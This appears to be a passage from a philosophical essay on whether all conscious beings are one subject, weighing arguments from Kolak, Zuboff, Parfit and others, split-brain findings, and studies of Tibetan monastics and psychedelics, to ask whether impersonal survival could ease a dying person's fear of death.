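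The view also differs from Goff's cosmopsychism, in which Fiona is an aspect of a conscious universe. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, whom Daniel Kolak quotes in *I Am You* (2004), thought that each conscious being is in a certain sense the whole of an eternal being, not a piece of it. If you were a piece, he argued, we would have to ask which piece. The physicist Freeman Dyson reached a similar view as a schoolboy and called it Cosmic Unity.

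### One person, or many selves with one self behind them

In *Does Panpsychism Mean that "We Are All One"?*, Mørch (2024) asks whether panpsychism would make selfishness irrational. Kuske and Roelofs explain that she distinguishes two views. On the "same-person" view, we are all literally one subject, which has trillions of streams of consciousness at once and mistakes itself for a separate subject in each of them. On the "same transcendental self" view, we are many empirical selves with different thoughts and memories, but in another sense we are all one transcendental self.

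Mørch doubts that the second view is coherent. One way to make sense of it is to compare the transcendental self to an actor and the empirical selves to his roles. But a role doesn't feel anything. If Fiona is only a role, the one subject feels her fear, and we are back to the same-person view. If she is a subject too, her fear has two subjects, and we need to know how they are related, which is the problem Albahari raised for Goff.

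Panpsychism implies neither view. Electrons and people could all be conscious and still be distinct subjects, just as two coins can both be made of copper. Some panpsychists think that human minds are new things that emerge from smaller minds, in which case there are many human minds. Even if a universal consciousness underlies every mind, Fiona could depend on it without being identical to it. To conclude that we are all one subject, a panpsychist has to add a premise about identity, such as that nothing could make two subjects distinct. According to Kuske and Roelofs, some panpsychists accept the one-subject view because it would help with the combination problem, since small subjects would not have to combine if there had only ever been one subject.

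The one-subject view doesn't need panpsychism either. Even if only animals are conscious, one subject could have all their experiences. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who calls the view "universalism", says in *One Self* (Zuboff, 1990) that it adds no strange new substance to the world.

### Kolak's borders and boundaries

*Awareness Monism (9/11)*, by Edralis, describes the three views of personal identity that Kolak distinguishes. Closed individualism is the ordinary view that each person is a separate, continuing individual. Empty individualism, which Kolak attributes to Parfit, is the view that the lines between persons are partly a matter of convention. Open individualism is Kolak's name for the view that there is only one person.

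Kolak calls any difference between people a border, such as having different bodies or memories or being in different places. A boundary is a border that makes them different persons. In *Personal Borders* (2004), he says that there is one person in the world, and that this denies the significance of our borders and not their existence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If there are many persons, at least one of the borders between them must be a boundary.
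2. The same person could exist on both sides of any of these borders.
3. So none of them has to be a boundary.
4. So there could be only one person.

Kolak supports the second premise for memory and character with a case much like Bernard Williams's torture puzzle. A virus called Memoraids gradually replaces all your memories and your personality, and you then suffer a period of intense pain. Kolak says he would fear the pain, not dying. To support the premise for place, he uses Parfit's fission case. He agrees with Parfit that the patient keeps what matters in survival, but he is sure that what matters is identity, so he concludes that one person can be in two places at once, with two separate streams of experience.

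Even if a person could cross each border separately, she might not be able to cross them all together. A table may stand after losing any one of its four legs, but not after losing all four. The victim of Memoraids keeps the same brain and body, and each of the people after fission has half of the patient's brain and all his memories, but Fiona and Fred share neither a brain nor memories.

Zuboff has an argument that might fill this gap. You would still have existed if one of your atoms or memories had been different, and the same seems true of a second small difference, and a third. Enough small differences would turn your body and mind into someone else's, so Zuboff concludes that you would still have been fully present. Parfit responded to a similar series by arguing that identity can be indeterminate, while a believer in souls can insist that there is a sharp line beyond which you would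 not exist. Zuboff rejects both answers because he thinks that an experience is either wholly yours or not yours at all, and that one atom could not make the difference. The series alone does not support his answer over Parfit's.

In *Identity borders*, Kolak (2004) claims only to have shown how open individualism could be possible despite the borders. Elsewhere in the book, he argues that it is the best explanation of who we are, partly because it would provide a foundation for global ethics. This ethical benefit may be a reason to hope open individualism is true, but it is not evidence for it.

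### What makes an experience mine

Wolfgang Fasching has a more direct argument. He thinks that an experience is not mine because it belongs to a particular person. As Edralis quotes him, it is the other way round, and this person is "me" because I am given it from the inside. The argument for a single subject is then:

1. An experience is mine because of the immediate way in which it is present, whatever it contains and whichever body it occurs in.
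2. This presence has no content of its own, so it cannot differ from one subject to another.
3. If it cannot differ, nothing makes it my presence in one case and yours in another.
4. So every experience is mine.

The obvious objection to the one-subject view is that my experiences are present to me and yours to you. Mørch thinks this "you" is only a point of view with no features of its own, so your point of view is exactly like mine. If there is only one subject, they are also the same point of view.

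But two things can be exactly alike and still be distinct. The article *Self-acquaintance, subjective character, and individuation* accepts that the presence of experience to itself is the same everywhere, and calls it a kind of universal. In that sense there is one subject, just as two ripe tomatoes share one colour. Yet "we are all distinct instances", so this doesn't make Fiona and Fred the same subject in the sense that matters for survival. The third step therefore seems to fail, because two experiences can be distinct by occurring separately, without any special ingredient in each that makes it mine or yours.

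In *Mineness and personal identity*, Edralis suggests instead that each subject has its own distinct "mineness". This would also block Fasching's conclusion, but Edralis admits that nobody could ever find out which mineness an experience had, even if it was her own experience from yesterday.

Zuboff thinks that experiences are more like novels than tomatoes. If a shop has two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*, it has only one novel and one Huck, and destroying a copy doesn't shorten the story or harm Huck. Perhaps two brains in exactly the same state likewise share one experience and one subject. The comparison is less convincing for pain, because someone who is torturing two exact duplicates seems to reduce the suffering if he lets one go.

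### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

Zuboff's argument from brain bisection, the operation that cuts the bridge between the hemispheres, does not need exact duplicates:

1. If a stroke destroyed either of your hemispheres, you would live on with the other.
2. So if surgeons only cut the connection between them, you would live on with both.
3. The two hemispheres would then have separate experiences that nobody was aware of together.
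4. So one subject can have experiences that it is not aware of together.
5. So the fact that nobody is aware of your experiences together with your neighbour's does not show that you are two subjects.

Zuboff imagines a button that temporarily numbs the bridge between the brain's hemispheres. You want to hear a concert on the radio but have some dreary studying to do, so you press the button, send the concert to your right hemisphere and study with your left. Zuboff's answer is that you will both enjoy the concert and suffer through the studying, though each will seem to be all you are doing.

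The third premise is partly a scientific claim. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues began testing people who had had the operation for epilepsy. In a typical experiment, the word "spoon" appears on the left of the screen, so only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient says he saw nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. But his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out a spoon from a group of hidden objects. Asked what he is holding, he says he doesn't know. Many researchers concluded that these patients had two streams of consciousness.

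In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues challenged this conclusion. Their two patients could report whether a shape had appeared anywhere in view, and where, either in words or with either hand. But the patients could not say whether shapes on opposite sides were the same. The researchers concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that one hemisphere might have passed hints to the other, for instance through small movements, and that each hemisphere has some control over both arms. The operation also leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres intact. The philosopher Tim Bayne has suggested that there may be only one stream of consciousness, which switches rapidly between the hemispheres.

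The extent of the cut matters too. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues published brain scans of patients who had had the operation. Complete cuts greatly reduced coordination between the hemispheres, but coordination was close to normal in a patient who had kept about a centimetre of the bridge. A few fibres may therefore be enough to keep a brain working as a whole, though we can't determine the number of subjects from a scan of coordinated activity.

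So the newer work has made it less certain that these patients have two streams, but has not disproved it. If they have only one, Zuboff loses his best real example, though he could still use Parfit's imaginary patient. If they have two, the experiments don't show whether the streams have one subject or two. Someone who believes there are two subjects can use the rule against branching to reject Zuboff's second premise, though that rule also had strange results. Even if Zuboff is right about the patient, the patient's two streams came from one earlier stream, which is not true of Fiona's and Fred's.

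### The improbability of your existence

Zuboff considers his statistical argument the strongest. He estimates that at least 200 million sperm compete at a conception, and on the ordinary view you would never have existed if a different one had fertilized the egg. Each of your parents also had to come from one particular sperm. The chance of all three is one in 200 million cubed, or 1 in 8 septillion (an 8 followed by 24 zeros), without counting earlier ancestors.

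1. On the ordinary view, it was almost impossible that you would exist.
2. On the one-subject view, you would have existed whichever sperm won, as long as something was conscious.
3. You do exist.
4. So your existence is overwhelming evidence for the one-subject view.

One objection is that unlikely things happen all the time, and somebody has to win a lottery. Zuboff replies that the win is a coincidence for the winner, though not for someone who meets him because he won. He imagines a huge hotel full of drugged sleepers. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin many times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. (Zuboff suggests 75 tosses, though it would take about 83 to match his odds.) In the easy game, they wake everybody. If you wake up, you should conclude that they almost certainly played the easy game.

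Zuboff came to this argument by thinking about why the laws of physics allow life. At first he took the fact that they do as evidence for many universes. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that someone who survives a long game of Russian roulette can't infer that many other people were playing, which is also the point of Goff's casino example. Zuboff eventually agreed, but added that other universes would make your existence less surprising if you would have existed in any of them that contained life.

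The hotel differs from a conception because you wake up without knowing how your coin landed, whereas we know that the sperm we came from won. Suppose that after you wake up, the organisers show you a film in which your coin lands in exactly the pattern that the hard game required. This was equally unlikely in either game, and once it had happened you were sure to wake up in either. So being awake no longer favours the easy game. We seem to be in the same position with our own conceptions.

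Zuboff could answer that, on his view, there was no pattern to match, because nobody's existence depended on a particular sperm. On the ordinary view, he would say, you were in effect picked at random from all possible subjects, nearly all of whom never exist. But the hotel contained real sleepers before anyone tossed a coin, whereas there was no crowd of possible people waiting to see whether they would be conceived. It is hard to say what picking you at random from possible people would mean.

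Even if the argument refutes the ordinary view, Parfit's view might explain your existence just as well. If there is no deep fact about which subject you are, then your parents had one child when they might have had a different one, and no special subject was lucky to exist.

### Separate awareness and separate subjects

Perhaps being one subject is just having experiences together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* describes Mary, who enjoys the warmth of her steering wheel while a song plays on the radio. She can be aware of both together and think of both as hers. Two people cannot do this with each other's feelings. If this is what separates one subject from another, the one-subject view is false by definition.

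Zuboff answers that your experience of taking the fifth bite of your breakfast 38 days ago was still yours, even though you have forgotten it and it has almost no connection with what you are experiencing now. Mørch gives the example of forgotten dreams, and asks why one person's experiences could not be cut off from each other across space if they can be across time.

But even if you have forgotten a breakfast, you have the same brain as the person who ate it and are psychologically continuous with them, whereas Fiona and Fred are not continuous with each other. Supporters of the one-subject view may reply that this only tells us which human being had the breakfast, not which subject. They then need to show that a subject is something more than a human being, and the arguments so far have not clearly done so.

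Edralis thinks that Kolak and Parfit do not really disagree, because Parfit is talking about human beings with particular psychologies, while Kolak is talking about an empty subject to which experiences appear. This is partly right, since Parfit could accept that there is "one subject" if that means only that all experiences are immediately present in the same way. But Kolak, unlike Parfit, also expects to feel what happens to everyone else.

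### Dreading everyone's pain

We normally think that if Fiona is going to the dentist tomorrow, she has a reason to dread it that Fred doesn't. On the one-subject view, the pain will be just as much Fred's as hers. Her special concern for her own future would therefore rest on a mistake, and so would the distinction between prudence and kindness. Zuboff accepts this and says that altruism would be impossible, because helping someone else would be a wider kind of self-interest, and that punishing a criminal for revenge would make no sense if the criminal and the victim are the same subject. He thinks evolution gave us the mistaken belief that we are separate subjects because animals that look after their own futures tend to survive.

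The one-subject view could be true even if nobody could live by it, but it also undermines some of its own support. Kolak's virus case relies on his fear of the coming pain as a sign that he will be the one who feels it. If the view is true, he has the same reason to fear every other pain in the world, but he doesn't. So his fear is not a reliable guide to which experiences will be his, and it can't show that he would survive the loss of his memories. Zuboff could say that the fear correctly picks out some of the pains that will be his and only fails to include the rest. That is possible, but people who reject the view could as easily say that the fear leaves out the other pains because they won't be his.

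If the view is true, Fiona's death ends her memories and character, but the same subject continues as long as anyone is conscious. If she dies partway through a detective novel and someone else reads the last three chapters, the same subject finds out who committed the murder, but without Fiona's memory of suspecting the butler.

### Clark's continuity without a continuing subject

The American philosopher Thomas Clark defends a view that sounds similar in his essay "Death, Nothingness, and Subjectivity" (1994). He points out that nobody will be there to experience the endless darkness or silence that many people who don't believe in an afterlife imagine death to be. He imagines someone who is unconscious for a long time while scientists change his memories and character. The same person wakes up if they change only a little, and a different person wakes up if they change almost everything.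 In both cases, whoever wakes up experiences no gap in consciousness.

Clark thinks one person's death is related to other people's lives in much the same way. Individuals begin and end, but experience is never absent from its own point of view. He calls this generic subjective continuity. He is a naturalist, and nothing in his account passes from the dead to the living, so a physicalist can accept it.

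It is less clear what this offers Fiona. Her experiences are not connected to anyone else's just because nobody experiences a gap between them. If a lamp goes out in London and another comes on in Paris, no light has travelled between them, even if nobody saw a dark interval. To say that the same subject has the later experiences, Clark needs the one-subject view or something like it. Otherwise he has told us only what we already knew, that other people will still be conscious after we die.

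### Huemer's argument from being alive now

In "Existence Is Evidence of Immortality" (2021), the American philosopher Michael Huemer argues that you can probably live again. Suppose that history lasts 80 billion years and you live for 80 of them. The chance that your life includes any particular moment is then one in a billion, and the longer history is, the smaller the chance. Huemer's argument is roughly:

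1. If the past is infinite and you can live only once, the probability that you would be alive now is zero.
2. If you can live many times, the probability is greater than zero.
3. You are alive now.
4. So either the past is finite or you can live more than once.

If the future is infinite, whatever allowed you to live now may well happen again. But physicists do not know whether there was any time before the Big Bang, so the past may be finite. Also, whenever you lived, you would have called that time "now", so it doesn't seem lucky that your life includes the present. Huemer can reply that the sleepers in the hotel also have to be awake to ask whether they were lucky, and that waking up is still evidence for them. This reply works only if there is a special present moment that your life might have missed, which eternalists deny. Zuboff uses the same improbability to argue against a moving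 present, and concludes that every experience is "now" when it occurs.

Huemer's argument requires only that the same person could exist again after a gap, so, like Clark's essay, it does not need consciousness to be fundamental. Souls would allow this, but so would a kind of physicalism on which you exist whenever a brain is in the right state, since atoms might fall into that arrangement again. Van Inwagen would say that the result was only a copy, and if two such brains formed at once, the same problem would arise as in fission.

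Zuboff had a similar hope in 1961, before he concluded that everyone is the same person. He and his friend Bert were in a cafeteria in Hartford, Connecticut, discussing an Arthur C. Clarke story in which an infinite universe contains exact duplicates of everything. He later concluded that if a meteorite killed you while you were reading a sentence, you would go on reading it wherever a duplicate of you did. If he was right, there is a Fiona somewhere who does remember suspecting the butler and who reads the last three chapters.

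## Whether impersonal survival should matter to us

Suppose consciousness goes on after Fiona dies, but nobody has her memories or character. She is terrified of dying and wants to know whether this is a reason to be less afraid.

### The low value of being someone

Schopenhauer thought that each of us is an appearance of a single will, and that we would lose almost nothing if our individuality ended at death. As Gäb presents his argument, only the species matters in nature. Flies return in the spring after the winter just as they return in the morning after the night, and the same is true of people. Schopenhauer called most people's individuality "wretched and worthless" and concluded that nobody has a good reason to want it to last.

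But nature's indifference is a poor guide to value. Nature is just as indifferent to species, most of which have died out. And if Fiona's individuality were worthless, losing it would not matter even if no consciousness survived. So in this argument, the will's survival adds no comfort for her. Schopenhauer did not think its survival was good news either, since he expected it to go on striving and suffering.

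William James took a gentler view. He thought that a brain limits consciousness, and that losing some of these limits might be less regrettable than we expect. Fiona would gladly lose her fear and perhaps her impatience. But people who want to be less limited usually want to survive to enjoy the change, and if nothing of hers remains in the universal consciousness, she also loses her sense of humour and her affection for her friends.

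### Parfit's glass tunnel

One can accept Parfit's consolation without thinking individuality is worthless. *So It Goes* reproduces a passage in which he says that when he believed in a deep fact about his own identity, his life seemed like a glass tunnel that he was moving through faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he gave up the belief, the glass walls disappeared. He thought the fear of distant death is not wholly natural and that beliefs about identity strengthen it. He admitted that some might find his view depressing, but according to Big Think's *Why Fearing Your Own Death May Make Little Sense*, he found it "liberating and consoling".

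In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit (1995) redescribes his death as the fact that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will be directly causally related to his brain, or connected in certain ways to his present experiences. He writes that this is all his death involves, and that "in that description, my death seems to disappear".

In *Survival by Redescription*, Hummel raises what he calls the Argument from Above, that something can be good or bad independently of the value of its parts. Suppose an orchestra breaks up. We could describe this as forty people no longer being in the same room on Thursday evenings. None of those absences is sad in itself, but the end of the orchestra may be.

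Parfit could answer that the end of an orchestra is sad because of the lost music, and that we should likewise ask what is lost when a person dies. But this makes his redescription less consoling. On his own theory, what matters in survival is the psychological connections between a person's present and later experiences, and death cuts these off. Weaker connections remain, such as a friend's memories of Fiona or a decision he makes because of her advice. These may be some comfort, but physicalists can take the same comfort. A universal consciousness that kept nothing of Fiona would be less connected with her, in Parfit's sense, than that friend is.

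### Other people will still be conscious

Gäb points out that even someone who believes in no afterlife can accept that consciousness will continue after her death, because other people will be conscious. She may be glad that others will outlive her, but this does not mean that she survives. Gäb doubts that a universal consciousness is any different. He sees no significant difference between a mind merging with it and a corpse being absorbed back into organic nature.

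A believer can reply that the universal consciousness, unlike Fred's, was in Fiona all along. The atoms in her body were too, so the reply succeeds only if the later experiences of this consciousness would be hers. The one-subject view claims they would be, but most theories of reabsorption leave this unclear.

People care about what happens to others after their own death. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die peacefully. He expects that most of us would be horrified and would lose interest in many of our projects. This suggests that other people's survival matters to us, but partly because they can carry on things we value, such as cancer research, and a formless consciousness will not carry them on.

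Gäb also considers the charge of sour grapes, that Schopenhauer and James belittled personal survival because they thought they couldn't have it. Even if that was their motive, they might have been right that personal survival isn't worth wanting. One test of the charge is whether they would have refused personal survival if offered it. Schopenhauer probably would have, since he thought it would have been better never to have existed. James later allowed that a larger self might keep a record of our lives, which suggests that he still found personal survival tempting.

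### What Fiona wants

Kuske and Roelofs think that whether impersonal survival should matter to a person depends on what she wants when she wants to survive. If Fiona and everyone else are fundamentally one universal subject, that subject will outlast her but won't keep her memories or character.

- **She wants only continued experience.** Then she gets everything she wants.
- **She wants her own psychology to continue.** Then she gets nothing, just as she would if she were reincarnated with no memory of this life.
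- **She wants both.** Then death should seem somewhat less like the end, but she still loses part of what she wanted.

Wanting only continued experience can mean two things. If a person would be satisfied with anybody's experience, someone else's is enough and she needs no universal subject. If she wants to be the one who has the experience, it matters a great deal that the subject is the same. Kuske and Roelofs say that in the second case her "true self" loses one perspective but still has much to experience. But that includes everyone else's pain as well as their pleasures.

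To find out what she wants, Fiona could imagine that she is dying and ask whether she would accept Leibniz's offer of the throne of China without her memories. If she thinks this would be no better for her than dying, she mainly wants her psychology to continue. If she would accept for her own sake, she also wants her experience to continue. Many people will be drawn to both answers, especially if they remember Williams's torture case. But most of the things Fiona wants to live for, such as finding out who the murderer was, require her memory, so impersonal survival would probably give her at most a small part of what she wants.

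### Tibetan monks and the fear of losing the self

Psychologists have studied whether beliefs like these make people less afraid of death. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. Buddhist philosophers teach that no self lasts from one moment to the next and that understanding this removes the fear of death. The monastics accepted the teaching, averaging 1.7 on a seven-point scale of belief in an unchanging core self, compared with 5.5 for Americans. Ninety-five per cent of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death.

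The monastics were by far the most afraid of the destruction of the self, although the researchers had expected them to be the least afraid of death. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.7, while the other groups averaged between 3.0 and 3.6. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.2. The monastics' overall fear of death was no higher than that of most other groups.

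The monastics were also less generous when participants imagined having a fatal disease and one dose of a medicine, which could give them six more months or go to a stranger. Among the monastics, 72 per cent would keep the dose even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with between 26 and 34 per cent in the three other groups that did this task.

The monastics believed in life after death at least as strongly as the other religious groups. So they expected something close to impersonal survival, an afterlife without a lasting self, and still feared losing the self. But rebirth differs from reabsorption. A comparison of groups at one time also can't show that the teaching made anyone more afraid, because people who are already frightened of death may be more likely to enter a monastery.

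Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics accept the teaching without fully feeling it, because remembering an experience makes it seem like one's own. They mention the *Life of Milarepa*, a Tibetan classic in which Milarepa describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones, and the grief reads as his own. Buddhists distinguish between a belief in the self, which argument can remove, and an innate sense of self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the results might differ for people who are. For now, the study is a reason to doubt that a philosophical argument alone will affect most people as it affected Parfit.

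### Psilocybin and death anxiety

Psychedelic drugs can give people a vivid experience of unity, which might affect their fear of death more than an argument does. Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues (2016) ran the largest trial with cancer patients, reported in *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*. They gave 51 people a high dose and a very low dose of psilocybin five weeks apart, varying which came first. *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics* (Barr, Giese and Moreton, 2025) reports that the patients' acceptance of death increased and was still higher six months later.

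In *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression*, Stephen Ross and colleagues compared psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin, in a similar trial of 29 patients in New York. They gave both with psychotherapy. According to Barr and colleagues, patients scored higher on a questionnaire about transcending death, but their death anxiety did not fall. A follow-up of 15 patients found less death anxiety up to four and a half years after treatment, but by then everyone had taken psilocybin, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

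*Confronting mortality* (Cohorst and Kajonius, 2026) combined eight studies of psychedelics, including one of MDMA. Death anxiety fell by an average of 0.70 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. But only 86 of about 3,000 participants were in clinical trials. Most of the others answered surveys about past experiences, and some surveys specifically recruited people whose attitudes to death had changed. The analysis also compared people before and after the drug, so it can't separate the drug's effect from those of therapy, time or hope.

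Hope may matter a lot, because people can usually tell whether they have taken a high dose of a psychedelic. Barr and colleagues reviewed 31 studies and found none that had measured how participants expected their attitudes to death to change. But in three surveys, between 3 and 17 per cent of respondents said they feared death more afterwards.

Even if the drugs make people less afraid of death, a belief that something survives may not be the reason. In the New York trial, participants gained a stronger sense of transcending death, but their death anxiety did not fall. Cohorst and Kajonius report a similar result among 54 regular users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew: those who had felt themselves die while taking it had a stronger sense of transcending death, but no less death anxiety. In another study, which compared ayahuasca users with non-users, acceptance of impermanence helped to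 explain differences in how they dealt with death. Accepting impermanence is closer to Parfit's consolation than to a belief in universal consciousness.

### Do psychedelics change what people believe?

In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after they attended a psychedelic ceremony. On average, beliefs moved away from physicalism and towards views such as panpsychism and dualism, by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. People whose beliefs moved further tended to report larger gains in well-being. In a depression trial, beliefs shifted in the same direction among 30 patients who took psilocybin, but not clearly among 29 who took an ordinary antidepressant.

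The shifts after ceremonies were linked to feeling emotionally in step with the group, and the strength of the link depended on how readily a person conformed to others. This suggests participants may partly have been picking up one another's beliefs.

Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, recruited people who already planned to take psilocybin, using advertisements that did not mention beliefs. Among 623 people, agreement with materialism, idealism and dualism hardly changed over the next two to three months. A smaller group became somewhat more inclined to say that insects, plants and fungi are conscious. Their agreement that the universe is conscious rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3, though it rose more among first-time psychedelic users.

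Surveys that rely on memory show larger changes in belief. Griffiths, Nayak and Singh, in *Belief changes associated with psychedelic use*, surveyed 2,374 people, who reported increases in several beliefs, including that consciousness exists after death. Thirty-six per cent said they had been non-believers before their experience, and 13 per cent said they were afterwards. When Nayak and colleagues asked people at the time, 24 per cent were non-believers before and 25 per cent after. Perhaps people exaggerate how sceptical they used to be, or people who converted are more likely to answer a survey about changed beliefs.

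*Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and well-being* reports the finding stated in its title, so idealists may benefit somewhat from their belief. But such a statistical link can't show whether the belief or the well-being came first, and happier people may find it easier to believe in a universal mind.

### Comfort and truth

Some critics worry that psychedelic therapy helps dying people by giving them reassuring but false beliefs. The philosopher Chris Letheby calls this the "comforting delusion objection". According to *Embodied Transformation*, he replies that the drugs do not reliably produce such beliefs and that patients can benefit without holding them. If he is right, the cancer trials are weak evidence about whether believing in a universal consciousness comforts anyone, because something else may have helped the patients.

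A belief can also comfort people without being true. Cohorst and Kajonius cite an earlier analysis in which strongly religious and strongly non-religious people both had less death anxiety than people who were unsure. The two groups can't both be right about what happens after death, so some of these less anxious people hold a false belief. Conversely, the Tibetan monastics fear losing the self, yet they may be right that there is no lasting self.

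A hospice doctor has good reason to welcome whatever makes Fiona less afraid, as long as it does her no harm. But if Fiona asks whether the idea of a universal consciousness should comfort her, the doctor can't answer by pointing out that it comforts her. Fiona would need some reason to think that this consciousness exists and that its survival would give her something she wants.
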